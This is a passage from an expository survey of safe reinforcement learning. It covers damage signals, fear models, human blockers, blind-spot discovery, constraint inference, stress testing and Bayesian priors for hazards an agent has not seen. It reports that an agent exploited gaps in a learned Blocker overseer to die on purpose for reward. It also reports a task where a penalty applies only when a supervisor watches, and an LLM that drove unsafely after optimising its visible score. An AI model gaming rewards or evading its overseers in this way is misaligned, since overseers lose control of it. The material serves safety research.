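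The hazards listed for the simulated landscapes also include landmines, and the robot is assumed to have a sensor whose reading rises near each one. Without that sensor, the robot could not tell the ground above a mine from the ground beside it, just as it could not tell the two buildings apart. The same is true of the 0.5% fall in the running example if the tile looks and feels like any other. To recognise that hazard before the first accident, the robot would need information that its own safe trials do not contain.

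## Can limited damage, human knowledge or simulation reveal hazards?

Evidence of a hazard that safe trials do not reveal could come from a few accidents, people who know about the danger, or a simulator.

### Learning from a damage signal

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner a damage signal after every step, which is 1 if the step did harm and 0 if it did not. This signal replaces a list of unsafe states.

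In the simplest version, the learner chooses repeatedly among several actions, and each action a causes damage with an unknown probability μ_a. If no risk of damage is acceptable, the learner permanently drops an action the first time it causes damage. It never drops a safe action, and it takes an unsafe one 1/μ_a times on average before dropping it. Castellano and colleagues define exposure as the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. For "forward", which has a 0.5% chance of causing a fall, the expected exposure is 200, but the robot falls only once.

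Tolerating a small risk means learning takes more trials and more falls, because the robot has to estimate the fall rate, not just find out whether falls happen. A 5% limit on the 20-step route allows a fall rate of about 0.25% per step. To test "forward" against this limit, the robot can calculate how likely its record would be at a rate of 0.25%, and divide that by how likely it would be at a clearly acceptable rate, such as 0.125%. Each fall doubles this ratio, and each clean trial lowers it by about 0.125%. The robot drops the action if the ratio reaches 20. This rule gives it at most a 5% chance of ever dropping an action whose true rate is 0.125% or less. If the true rate is 0.5%, the test takes about 1,350 to 1,660 trials on average, with seven or eight falls.

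In an MDP, the harm may come several steps after the mistake. Castellano and colleagues therefore keep a value B(s, a) for every state-action pair, which starts at 0 and changes to −∞ when the learner finds the pair unsafe. This happens if the pair causes damage, or if it leads to a state where every action already has the value −∞. The bans thus spread backwards from the damage. The expected number of samples T needed to find all unsafe pairs satisfies

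E[T] ≤ (L + 1) · (|S||A| / ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is a minimum transition probability and L is the lag, the longest the learner may have to wait for the damage to show. The same formula bounds the expected exposure, since the learner cannot take more unsafe actions than it takes samples. For a grid world with 400 states, four actions, ρ = 0.5% and a lag of one step, the bound is 4.7 million samples. Castellano and colleagues admit that it is loose. It also greatly overstates the number of accidents, because the learner bans a pair as soon as it does damage, so each of the 1,600 pairs can do damage only once.

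The bound assumes a finite MDP in which the learner can sample any state-action pair at will, but a physical robot cannot jump to an arbitrary tile. As before, a learner that does not know the minimum probability cannot tell when it has found every hazard. As worded, the theorem also makes ρ a lower limit only on the probabilities of next states. Suppose an action always leads to the same tile, which damages the robot on one visit in 1,000. The only transition probability is 100%, yet the robot needs 1,000 visits on average to discover the danger. For the bound to hold, ρ must be a lower limit on the damage probabilities too.

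The main algorithm bans every action with any chance of damage, so it would rule out the 20-step route because of the 0.5% risk. Castellano and colleagues also describe a version that allows a fixed number of damaging events per run and adds the remaining allowance to the state.

The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to avoid walls and an obstacle. After two million practice episodes, an agent that used the learned bans reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of its later training. A standard agent succeeded in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and again after 50,000. The comparison leaves out collisions during the two million practice episodes.

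### Fear of states near past accidents

A neural network can forget an accident that a table of bans would keep on record. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues study deep Q-networks, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Once such a network has learned to avoid a catastrophe, examples of that catastrophe become rare in the training data. The network then gradually forgets the danger, and the agent repeats its mistake.

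Their remedy is a second network, the fear model. After each catastrophe, the program adds the last few states before it to a "danger" collection and earlier states to a "safe" one. The fear model learns to tell the two apart. When the agent enters a state s, it receives a penalty of λ · F(s), where F(s) is the fear model's output, between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The danger collection keeps its examples even after the agent stops having accidents.

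In one test, a player on a hill earned more reward the higher it stood, but fell off if it went too far. The ordinary network first learned to avoid the edge, then drifted back to always climbing. With intrinsic fear, the agent stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where a cart balances a pole, some runs failed because the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, which was too late. Lipton and colleagues therefore widened the danger zone to 20 steps. Results on three Atari games were mixed. In Seaquest, the agent with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the ordinary one but had about as many catastrophes.

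The fear model's output is not a reliable probability of an accident, because the model trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples. Suppose the tile before the pit makes up a fifth of the danger collection and a twentieth of the safe one. The best possible fear model would then score the tile at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80%, although the chance of falling from it is 0.5%. The score can help the robot avoid the tile, but a shield could not compare it with a 5% risk limit.

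Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces the average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average loss per step is at most λε, where ε is the share of time that the best policy spends there. In the hill experiment λ was 40, so the loss is at most 0.04 for ε = 0.1%. At ε = 5%, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible reward. The same may well be true for a robot whose only route passes the pit.

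Unlike the bans of Castellano and colleagues, fear can carry over to similar states the agent has never entered. But it does not guarantee that accidents will stop, and someone or something must still recognise the catastrophes.

### Warnings for a language model

An agent can also learn from damage signals by writing safety rules in plain language. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gave large language models small grid-world tasks with a visible score and a hidden score that included safety. The model planned its moves, received a one-bit warning for each dangerous step and then rewrote its rules before the next round. One of its rules was that certain cells were "directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous". This correctly identified a hazard in which the agent could push a box into a corner and be unable to get it out.

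The experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash over three rounds of three episodes, with three random seeds. For both models, the median number of warnings in the final round was zero in at least four of the five grid worlds. Reflecting on the visible score alone could make behaviour less safe. In a boat-race task, Claude drove safely with a fixed prompt, but after reflecting on its score it went the wrong way round and triggered a median of 45 warnings.

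A lack of warnings did not always mean safe behaviour. In one task, crossing a tile carries a penalty of 30 points, but the visible score includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. The warning appears when the hidden score is lower than the visible one, so an agent that crosses the tile in front of the supervisor gets no warning. The text reports a safe hidden score of 41 for both models, but the results table gives Claude a median score of 25 and a median of zero warnings. One safe episode with 41 points and two penalised ones with 17 would average 25.

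Gallego also added false alarms. When half of all harmless steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in the supervisor task. The tests did not include missed warnings, which matter more for discovering hazards. A few episodes were enough because the dangers in these tasks were mostly predictable consequences of a particular move. If the robot crossed its tile once in each of nine episodes, it would have only a 4.4% chance of ever falling and receiving a warning.

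### A person who can block an action

A person who recognises a danger in time can prevent even the first accident. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human watch an agent play Atari games and replace any catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, the human handed over to the Blocker, a neural network trained on the human's decisions.

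Two games had simple catastrophes, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and the agents learned both games without causing any. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the death rate fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

A learned overseer can fail to recognise some hazards, and an agent that profits from these failures will tend to find them. This happened with an earlier Blocker for Road Runner, a game in which dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level and collect more points. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data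 and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

The human's time is the main expense. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, supervision took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 attempts, or about 4.4 hours. This was short because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. An agent that attempted one only every 100,000 observations would need 110 days of supervision to provide the same 120 examples. Training an overseer therefore takes more human time when the agent is safer, unless the agent deliberately seeks out dangerous situations.

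Recent work tries to reduce this burden for physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an intervention agent that learns alongside the robot's policy. The agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to return control, and a human can still take over. This human backup matters a lot for unknown hazards, because the agent may fail, as the Blocker did, to recognise a danger unlike those it has learned from.

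### Finding out where the learner is blind

A human can see that the floor is wet even if the robot cannot sense moisture. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) use this kind of human knowledge to find states where the agent's description of the world leaves out something important. They call a state a blind spot if it covers several real situations and the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of them. One "unacceptable" label is therefore enough to mark a state as a blind spot, but the state could still be one however many "acceptable" labels it receives.

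Suppose the floor is wet on one pass in ten, and an overseer labels "forward" as unacceptable whenever it is. The robot then has a 95% chance of receiving such a label within 29 passes. It would need 598 passes to have the same chance of observing at least one fall. With the overseer, the robot can be warned in fewer passes and without having to fall, but the overseer has to know that wet floors are dangerous. The robot also can't tell from the label that moisture is the missing variable, so it would have to ask for help on every pass, including the nine in ten that are dry.

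To predict blind spots in unlabelled states, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots are related to features the agent can observe. For example, an agent that cannot recognise ambulances may still detect that they tend to be large. Their method estimates which labels are reliable, then trains a classifier on them.

They tested it on two games with hidden features. In Catcher, the agent had learned to catch falling fruit, but some fruit was now bad and looked the same to the agent. The quality of the predictions depended on how the overseer gave feedback. They measured it with the F1 score, which is 1 if the classifier flags all blind spots and nothing else. When the overseer objected only to serious mistakes, the scores for unseen states were:

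- 0.70 with labels for randomly chosen states
- 0.52 when the overseer corrected the agent during play
- 0.15 when the overseer demonstrated the task and then reviewed the actions where the agent would have chosen differently

Demonstrations did badly because an expert who stays away from bad fruit provides no labels for states close to it. In the other game, FlappyBird, the agent could ask for help in suspected blind spots. Its average reward was −316 without help and about 13 when it asked in every state. With a classifier trained on corrections, it asked in 14% of states and scored −125. With reviewed demonstrations, it asked in 5% of states and scored −373, worse than with no help. The overseer in all these tests was a program with access to the best policy, so the results do not include human mistakes.

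### What a demonstration leaves open

People often avoid dangers without explaining them, and a learner can try to infer the rules they follow from their behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the learner a model of the environment, a reward function and a set of expert demonstrations. The learner then looks for forbidden states or actions that would explain why the expert passed up routes with higher reward.

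The algorithm infers constraints from an expert's demonstrations, assuming that the expert chooses a route with probability proportional to e^R, where R is the route's total reward. Forbidding a state removes all routes through it and makes the remaining ones more likely. The algorithm selects the constraint that removes the most probable routes without removing any that the expert took, then repeats the search. Since adding more constraints can always improve the fit, the algorithm needs a stopping rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this as a trade-off between the likelihood of the demonstrations and the number of constraints.

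Consider a small grid in which every step costs one point and a wall separates X from C:

| B | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Start | X | Goal |

The direct route through X costs two points and the detour through B, C and D costs four. An expert takes the detour ten times in a row. X may be forbidden, or the expert may simply dislike it, for example because it is muddy. The following table shows how well each explanation fits, if the expert never turns back:

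| Explanation | Chance of one detour | Chance of ten detours |
|---|---|---|
| X is ordinary floor | 11.9% | less than one in a billion |
| X costs 3 extra points | 73.1% | 4.4% |
| X costs 12 extra points | 99.995% | 99.95% |
| X is forbidden | 100% | 100% |

The demonstrations practically rule out that X is ordinary floor, but they don't show whether it is banned or only heavily penalised. It would take about 66,000 detours to make a ban 20 times as likely as an extra penalty of 12 points. If the expert always takes the best route, no number of demonstrations can distinguish a ban from an extra penalty above two points, because both produce the same behaviour.

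Scobee and Sastry avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward function is correct, so the learner must attribute every unexpected detour to a constraint. If the designer forgot that people dislike mud, the learner will wrongly treat muddy tiles as forbidden. This mistake is usually harmless for a robot, though it may close a useful route. Missing a real hazard is more dangerous. If a pit lies in a corner that no sensible route crosses, the demonstrations will contain no detour around it. And if an expert who does not know about the pit crosses its tile safely even once, the algorithm can no longer forbid that tile.

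*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to continuous environments with unknown dynamics. Its program trains a neural network to estimate whether each state-action pair is permitted. It repeatedly trains an agent under the current constraints, compares the agent's behaviour with the expert's, and adjusts the network to discourage actions that the agent takes and the expert avoids. In the paper's example, a lion stands on the shorter of two bridges in the real world but is missing from the simulator. The expert takes the longer bridge, and the agent learns to do the same without representing the lion.

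### Searching a simulator for accidents

Random testing in a simulator wastes most runs on situations where nothing goes wrong. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for accidents. As *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains, the learning program controls disturbances to the system under test, such as the behavior of other vehicles or sensor errors. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. The program earns reward for causing a failure and for using likely disturbances.

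Suppose the simulated robot would fall into the pit after either a single slip, which has a probability of 0.5%, or two independent sensor errors, which have a probability of 1% each. The probability of both errors occurring is 0.01%, so the slip is 50 times as likely and the search should favor it. Without the reward for likelihood, the search might find only accidents so improbable that engineers wouldn't need to prevent them.

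*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. The tests found several categories of near mid-air collision, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than an established tree-search method, and found them more efficiently.

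Stress testing finds a likely way to fail, but it does not estimate how often the system fails. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) does both with a learned failure predictor. A good agent rarely fails, so it provides little data for training the predictor. The method therefore trains the predictor on data from related but less robust agents, which fail more often, then uses it to choose test situations for the final agent. In simulated humanoid and driving tests, this found catastrophic failures and estimated failure rates "multiple orders of magnitude faster" than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. The speedup depends on the final agent failing in situations similar to those where the weaker agents failed. If the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor may direct the tests away from it.

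### Correcting for unfair tests

Tests that focus on dangerous situations produce too many failures, so the tester has to correct the estimated rate. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each result by

w = probability of the situation in normal use / probability of the situation in the test

In the running example, the floor is wet on 10% of passes, and the robot falls on 5% of wet passes and never on dry ones. A tester who runs 1,000 random simulations can expect 100 wet passes and five falls. Five falls would give an estimated fall rate of 0.5%, with a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points.

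If the tester instead makes the floor wet in 90% of simulations, 1,000 runs produce 45 falls on average. Each counts as 0.10/0.90, or one ninth, of a fall, so the total is again five and the estimate remains 0.5%. The standard error shrinks to about 0.07 percentage points. Random testing would need over nine times as many runs for the same precision. The first fall also comes after 22 runs on average instead of 200. The possible reduction in runs is larger when the dangerous condition is rarer than one pass in ten.

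Testing the robot only on wet floors can hide a hazard. If it also fell on 0.1% of dry passes, the true overall rate would be 0.59%, but the estimate from wet floors alone would still be 0.5%. Weighting the results cannot correct for a situation that was never tested. The tester should therefore keep some runs for conditions that the failure predictor rates as safe.

Setting the weights correctly also requires knowing how common each situation is in normal use. If the real floor is wet on 30% of passes rather than the assumed 10%, the true fall rate is 1.5%, but even a million simulations based on the 10% figure would give 0.5%.

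### Hazards that the simulator cannot produce

Neither search nor importance weighting can reveal a hazard that is missing from the simulator's code, because the hazard then has probability zero under every choice of test conditions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there will confidently drive on when it meets a real ambulance. Saunders and colleagues say that accurately simulating people is infeasible for many tasks, even though safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

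A simulator can still reveal hazards that are missing from the learner's own model. The programmer may have written only the laws of motion and the shape of the floor, without listing "falls into the pit" as an outcome of "forward". The fall then follows from the physics, and the learner can add it to the support. But someone must define what counts as a failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives the search a target set of failure states, such as collisions or near misses. If a low tile wrecks the robot's equipment and nobody has included that outcome in the set, the search isn't directed toward it.

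### What each source costs and can reveal

The robot needs 200 passes on average to discover the wet-floor hazard by falling. An overseer who objects to every wet pass reveals it after ten passes on average, without a fall. A simulator that includes moisture reveals it after 22 runs on average if 90% of them are wet, but building the simulator may cost far more than running it.

| Source | Main cost | Unseen transition | Missing label | Missing state or variable |
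|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage signal | Accidents | Yes, once it occurs | Yes, if the signal registers the harm | New states on entry, but a missing variable looks like chance |
| Human blocking | Constant attention | If the person foresees it | Yes | The person can react to it, but a learned Blocker may lack the information |
| Blind-spot labels | Expert labels and later calls for help | If the person foresees it | Yes | Marks the affected states without naming the variable |
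| Demonstrations | Expert runs and a correct reward function | No, only that the expert avoids something | Suggests one, but may confuse danger with dislike | Only through the expert's detours |
| Simulator search | Building the simulator and defining failure | If the simulator can produce it | No | If the simulator includes it |

Human advice and simulation cause less damage than real trials, but both can miss the same hazard. An engineer who does not know about the pit will probably leave it out of the simulator, and will see no reason to block the robot from taking "forward". More simulated runs or more labels from the same engineer would not help. A real fall doesn't depend on what the engineer knows, so a few trials with a net over the pit could reveal the hazard.

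## Can a Bayesian model replace the intervals?

An engineer and a robot's trials can each miss hazards that the other would reveal, and Bayesian statistics offers a standard way to combine the engineer's knowledge with the trial data. She starts with a prior, a probability distribution over what she considers plausible before any trials. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data to give a posterior distribution. An interval gives only the lowest and highest fall rates that the robot must allow for, whereas a posterior also gives how probable the rates in between are.

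### Imaginary trials

The usual prior for an action with m listed successors is the Dirichlet distribution, which covers all the ways of dividing 100% among them. It has a positive weight α_i for each successor i. If successor i then occurs k_i times, the posterior is another Dirichlet distribution with weights α_i + k_i. The prior weights thus work like imaginary trials that the designer adds to the record. The posterior mean for successor i is

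(α_i + k_i) / Σ_j (α_j + k_j)

The robot has moved ahead 240 times, stayed put 60 times and never fallen. If each of the three successors starts with weight 1, the posterior weights are 241, 61 and 1, and the mean chance of a fall is 1/303. The following table compares this prior with two alternatives:

| Prior | Mean chance of a fall per step | 97.5% upper limit | Chance of a fall in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
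| Weight 1 for each successor | 0.33% | 1.21% | 6.2% |
| Weight 0.01 for each successor | 0.003% | 0.016% | 0.06% |
| Pit not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true figures are 0.5% per step and 9.5% for the route. A shield with a 5% limit would block the route with weight 1 but allow it with weight 0.01. With weight 1, the upper limit of 1.21% almost matches the Clopper–Pearson limit of 1.22%. If the pit is not listed, its probability stays at zero whatever the data. A recorded fall would then be impossible under every distribution in the model, and Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

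Neither weight is neutral. Both priors have a mean fall rate of one third. Before the robot has taken a step, the prior with weight 1 assigns a 0.2% probability to fall rates below 0.1%, while the prior with weight 0.01 assigns them a 62% probability.

A lemma in *EUBRL* (2025) splits the error of the posterior mean into a part from the data and a part from the prior:

error = n/(n + α₀) · (observed frequency − true probability) + α₀/(n + α₀) · (prior mean − true probability)

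Here n is the number of trials and α₀ is the sum of the prior weights. When each prior weight is 1, the clean record makes the estimate 0.495 percentage points too low, and the prior raises it by 0.325 points. The prior's guess of one third is far too high, and this error protects the robot from the fall it has not seen.

The protection disappears if the shield uses the mode of the posterior, its most probable point, instead of the mean. Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on the mode, and the formula for the mode subtracts 1 from each weight. With a prior weight of 1, the estimate for the fall is (1 + 0 − 1)/300, which is again zero. They acknowledge that a single estimate like this leaves out the uncertainty, which their intervals have to add back.

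### Leaving the list of successors open

A designer who cannot name the successors could list every state on the map. According to *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026), a weight of 1 for every state is a common choice when there is no prior information. On a map with 400 states, the prior then has a total weight of 400, more than the 300 trials. The model assigns a probability of only 34% to moving ahead and 57% to the 398 states that have never followed "forward". Adding harmless states to the map also lowers the estimated probability of the pit, in this case from 0.33% to 0.14%.

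Smaller weights solve the first problem but make the second worse. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes in its complexity analysis that the total prior weight stays bounded as the number of states grows. If a total weight of 3 is spread over the 400 states, the mean chance of falling into the pit is 0.0025%.

Friedman and Singer (1998), in *Efficient Bayesian Parameter Estimation in Large Discrete Domains*, treat the support itself as unknown. They had in mind problems such as predicting the next word of a text, where the dictionary is huge but only a few words are likely to follow "Bosnia". Their prior has three levels. It first gives a probability P(k) to each possible number k of successors. It then treats all sets of k states as equally likely, and finally places a Dirichlet prior with weight α per state on the chosen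 set. This involves an enormous number of sets, but the calculation needs only one term for each size. After n trials with k₀ different outcomes, the posterior probability of size k is proportional to

P(k) · k!/(k − k₀)! · Γ(kα)/Γ(kα + n)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For a set of size k, the chance that the next outcome is new is (k − k₀)α/(kα + n), and averaging this over all sizes gives the total probability that the model reserves for unseen outcomes.

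Suppose that α is 1 and that every number of possible successors from 1 to 400 is equally likely at first. After the robot's 300 trials, the model assigns a probability of 98% to the hypothesis that "forward" has only the two observed successors, and 0.0067% to seeing a new one on the next trial. With α = ½, which makes rare outcomes more plausible, the probability of a new successor is 0.029%. The map's size hardly affects this probability, which is 0.0064% with α = 1 and three states instead of 400. Friedman and Singer use this property to extend the method to an unlimited number of outcomes.

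The Dirichlet process also works without a list. After n trials, the next outcome is new with probability θ/(n + θ), where θ is the concentration parameter. Otherwise it repeats an earlier outcome, with a probability proportional to how often that outcome has occurred. With θ = 1, the probability reserved for a new outcome after 300 trials is 1/301, or 0.33%. *Sparse Adaptive Dirichlet-Multinomial-like Processes* recommends setting θ to m/(2 ln[(n + 1)/m]), where m is the number of different outcomes so far. For the robot, this gives a θ of about 0.20.

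| Model | Probability reserved for unseen outcomes after 300 trials |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet, three listed successors, weight 1 | 0.33% |
| Dirichlet, 400 listed states, weight 1 | 57% |
| Sparse prior over supports, α = 1 | 0.0067% |
| Sparse prior over supports, α = ½ | 0.029% |
| Dirichlet process, θ = 1 | 0.33% |
| Dirichlet process, θ = 0.20 | 0.066% |

Every row uses the same data, yet the largest reserve is about 8,500 times the smallest. When the record contains no surprises, the prior largely determines the reserve. All these models can at least add the pit to their support after a fall, provided that the pit is on the model's list or the model needs no list.

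A model can predict well on average and still reserve too little probability for new events. Friedman and Singer tested their prior on predicting the next character in a collection of computer files, with 170 megabytes for training and 35 for testing. They measured errors by perplexity, where a value of 100 means that the model typically gave the character that occurred a probability of 1 in 100. Their method had the lowest overall perplexity, at about 28.0 compared with 28.19 and 28.20 for two established methods. But for characters that had never appeared in the same context before, its perplexity was over 3,800, compared with 803 and 142. It was more accurate on frequent events but less accurate on new ones, which suits text compression better than safety. Friedman and Singer also suggest applying their method to reinforcement learning, because an MDP may have many states and few visits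 to each. *Structured priors for sparse probability vectors* (Heiner, Kottas and Munch, 2018) develops two more priors for data where most categories have negligible probability, and applies them to Markov chains.

### A new outcome comes without a danger rating

A shield's decision depends on how dangerous an outcome is as well as how likely it is. The Dirichlet process with θ = 1 gives a 6.3% chance of a new outcome in the next 20 steps. If the designer gives every new outcome a danger rating of 1, the robot's risk is 6.3% and the shield blocks the route. If she instead assumes that new outcomes are spread evenly over a map of 400 tiles, ten of which are pits, the risk is about 0.16% and the shield allows it.

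The 300 trials cannot show which rating is right, because the robot would have the same record whether the undiscovered outcome was a fall or a harmless slide onto the next tile. Rating everything new as dangerous is safe, but a robot arm that sorts household objects might then stop whenever an object landed in an unfamiliar position.

A Bayesian model can include uncertain labels if there is evidence about them. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a robot's sensors could supply a probability that a state is unsafe instead of a yes-or-no label. A low tile with a 30% chance of being dangerous would then have a danger rating of 0.3, but the 30% has to come from the sensors or a person.

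### Credible sets for robust planning

A planner can use the posterior much like an interval by preparing for the worst case inside a credible set, a region that contains, say, 95% of the posterior probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compare such sets with regions based on Hoeffding's inequality. They use a fixed dataset and seek a lower limit on the reward that a policy will earn.

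Their sets contain all distributions within a certain total distance of a central estimate. For one action with three successors, 300 trials and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding region lets an adversary raise the chance of a fall to 9.2%. The region has to grow with the number of states, and on a map of 400 states it would allow a 68% chance. For three successors with prior weight 1, a credible set of the same shape allows about 5%. Most of this smaller set's size still comes from uncertainty about the split between moving ahead and staying put, which doesn't affect the robot's risk.

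Petrik and Russell's main method, RSVF, avoids this waste. It solves the planning problem, calculates how much each successor matters in the solution, and builds a set just large enough to be safe for those values. It then solves the problem again and repeats until the set covers the new solution. Since only the pit matters on the 20-step route, the method needs only the 95% limit on the chance of a fall, which is 0.99%. It may not terminate, in which case it can use the larger credible sets instead.

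In a test with one action and five successor states, RSVF's limit was too optimistic in about 5% of cases, which is what a 95% guarantee permits. The Hoeffding regions and ordinary credible sets were never too optimistic, so they were more cautious than necessary. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem, the prior carried little information, and ordinary credible sets did only slightly better than the Hoeffding regions, while RSVF did much better. In a model of a growing animal population, the prior contained the growth equation, and both Bayesian methods benefited from it.

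These results are a good reason to fit the set to the decision, but doing so does not require Bayesian statistics. After 300 trials without the fall, the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its probability is also 0.99%. RSVF's advantage on the robot's route therefore comes from ignoring the irrelevant split and avoiding Hoeffding's inequality. A prior makes a real difference only when it adds information.

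In their comparison, Petrik and Russell make the Hoeffding regions less cautious by assuming that any transition missing from the dataset is impossible. Under this assumption, the robot would rule out the pit after 300 trials that never led to it, and would calculate a risk of zero. The Bayesian sets still allow for the pit if the prior gives it positive probability, so in this respect they are safer than the modified Hoeffding regions.

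### Planning for the worst runs

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) addresses the risks of bad luck and wrong beliefs together. The agent maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of runs. Its state includes its whole history, which determines the posterior, so it can account for what it will learn as it acts.

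This is equivalent to playing against an adversary that can multiply the probability of any complete run by up to 1/α. The adversary can use this factor to make a bad environment more likely, which exploits epistemic uncertainty, or to make bad luck within an environment more likely, which exploits aleatoric uncertainty.

With weight 1 for each successor, the robot has a 6.2% chance of falling on its route. The chance rises to 31% in the worst 20% of runs, and in the worst 3%, every run ends in a fall. With weight 0.01, only about 2% of the runs in the worst 3% end in a fall. If the pit is missing from the list of successors, its probability is zero and remains zero when the adversary multiplies it by 33. The adversary of an interval MDP could at least use the interval's upper bound for a fall, if it had one.

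An experiment by Rigter and colleagues shows why replacing a posterior with its mean is risky. An agent with 10 units of money may bet in six rounds. It does not know its chance of winning, but its prior for that chance has a mean of 10/11. If the chance of losing were exactly 1/11 in every round, the probability of six losses in a row would be one in 1.8 million. Under the prior, it is 1.9%, because the game may be one that the agent usually loses. A planner that used only the mean ended with nothing in the worst 3% of runs. Rigter and colleagues' method, set to the same 3%, kept an average of 9.98 units by hardly betting.

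In the second task, a car chose between roads with uncertain travel times. In the worst 3% of trips, the risk-averse planner scored 23.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for a planner that maximised the expected score. Over all trips, the risk-averse planner averaged 29.6 and the other planner 50.2. Planning is slow because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Rigter and colleagues drew the environment for each of the 2,000 test runs from the agent's own prior, so they did not test how the planner performs when the prior is wrong.

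*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to the posterior alone and averages over the randomness within each environment. For the robot with weight 1, the average fall rate over the worst 5% of the posterior is 1.31%. The extra caution from CVaR shrinks as data accumulate, typically in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The agent therefore eventually accepts a known risk that Rigter and colleagues' agent would continue to avoid.

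Counting transitions is impossible when states are continuous, such as positions and speeds. In that case, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) trains several neural networks as alternative models of the environment. Each starts with the same probability, and every observed transition multiplies a model's probability by the likelihood the model gave it. Suppose one of five otherwise identical models includes the 0.5% chance of a fall and the others give a fall zero probability. After 300 trials without a fall, the first model's probability drops from 20% to 5.3%, and a single fall then raises it to 100%. If none of the five models includes the possibility of a fall, updating their probabilities cannot add it.

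### Cautious exploration and the accurate prior

Mitta and colleagues use the posterior while the agent is still learning. Their agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, but it does not know how reliably its actions work. It calculates the mean ϱ̄ and the variance V of its risk over the next few steps, and then the limit

Φ = ϱ̄ + √( V · C/(1 − C) )

By Cantelli's inequality, the risk is below Φ with posterior probability at least C. The agent may take an action if Φ is at most the permitted risk. If no action qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

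For the robot's next step, with weight 1 per successor, the estimated risk has a mean of 0.330% and a standard deviation of 0.329%. At C = 95%, Φ is 1.76%, so a limit of 1% blocks "forward". The exact 95% limit of this posterior is 0.99%, so the general inequality overstates the risk. The agent lowers C each time it visits a state, and once C falls to 80%, the robot may move forward even if its estimate of the risk has not changed. Eventually, the agent relies on the mean alone.

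The main experiment was a slippery bridge in a grid of 400 states, where each move went in a random direction 4% of the time. The agent could move in four directions or stay put. Mitta and colleagues compared three priors, giving the intended move a weight of 1, 12 or 96 and every other outcome a weight of 1. The last prior matched the true probabilities exactly. The results are averages over ten agents:

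| Prior weight of the intended move | Permitted risk | Episodes | Crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 1 | 33% | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| 12 | 1% | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 96 (accurate) | 1% | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| 96 (accurate) | 0.33% | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| Standard learner with a penalty | none | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

With a permitted risk of 1%, the agent with the accurate prior had almost 30 times as many accidents as the one with weight 12. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurate prior put the chance of slipping onto one neighbouring square at 1%, which was just within the limit, so the agent walked next to unsafe squares. The prior with weight 12 put the same chance at 6.25%, so the agent kept its distance. As with the robot's weight of 1, overestimating the danger provided a safety margin. When the designer lowered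 the permitted risk to 0.33%, the agent with the accurate prior was nearly as safe and crossed the bridge more often.

Exaggerating the risk can also backfire. The agent with weight 1 for every outcome judged all actions near an unsafe square to be too risky and could not tell which was safest. It picked one at random and, if nothing went wrong, chose the same action on every later visit. One agent kept choosing to stay in place until it slipped off the square by chance. In a version with diagonal moves, the prior with weight 12 led to only 17.6 crossings in 500 episodes but still 14.5 accidents.

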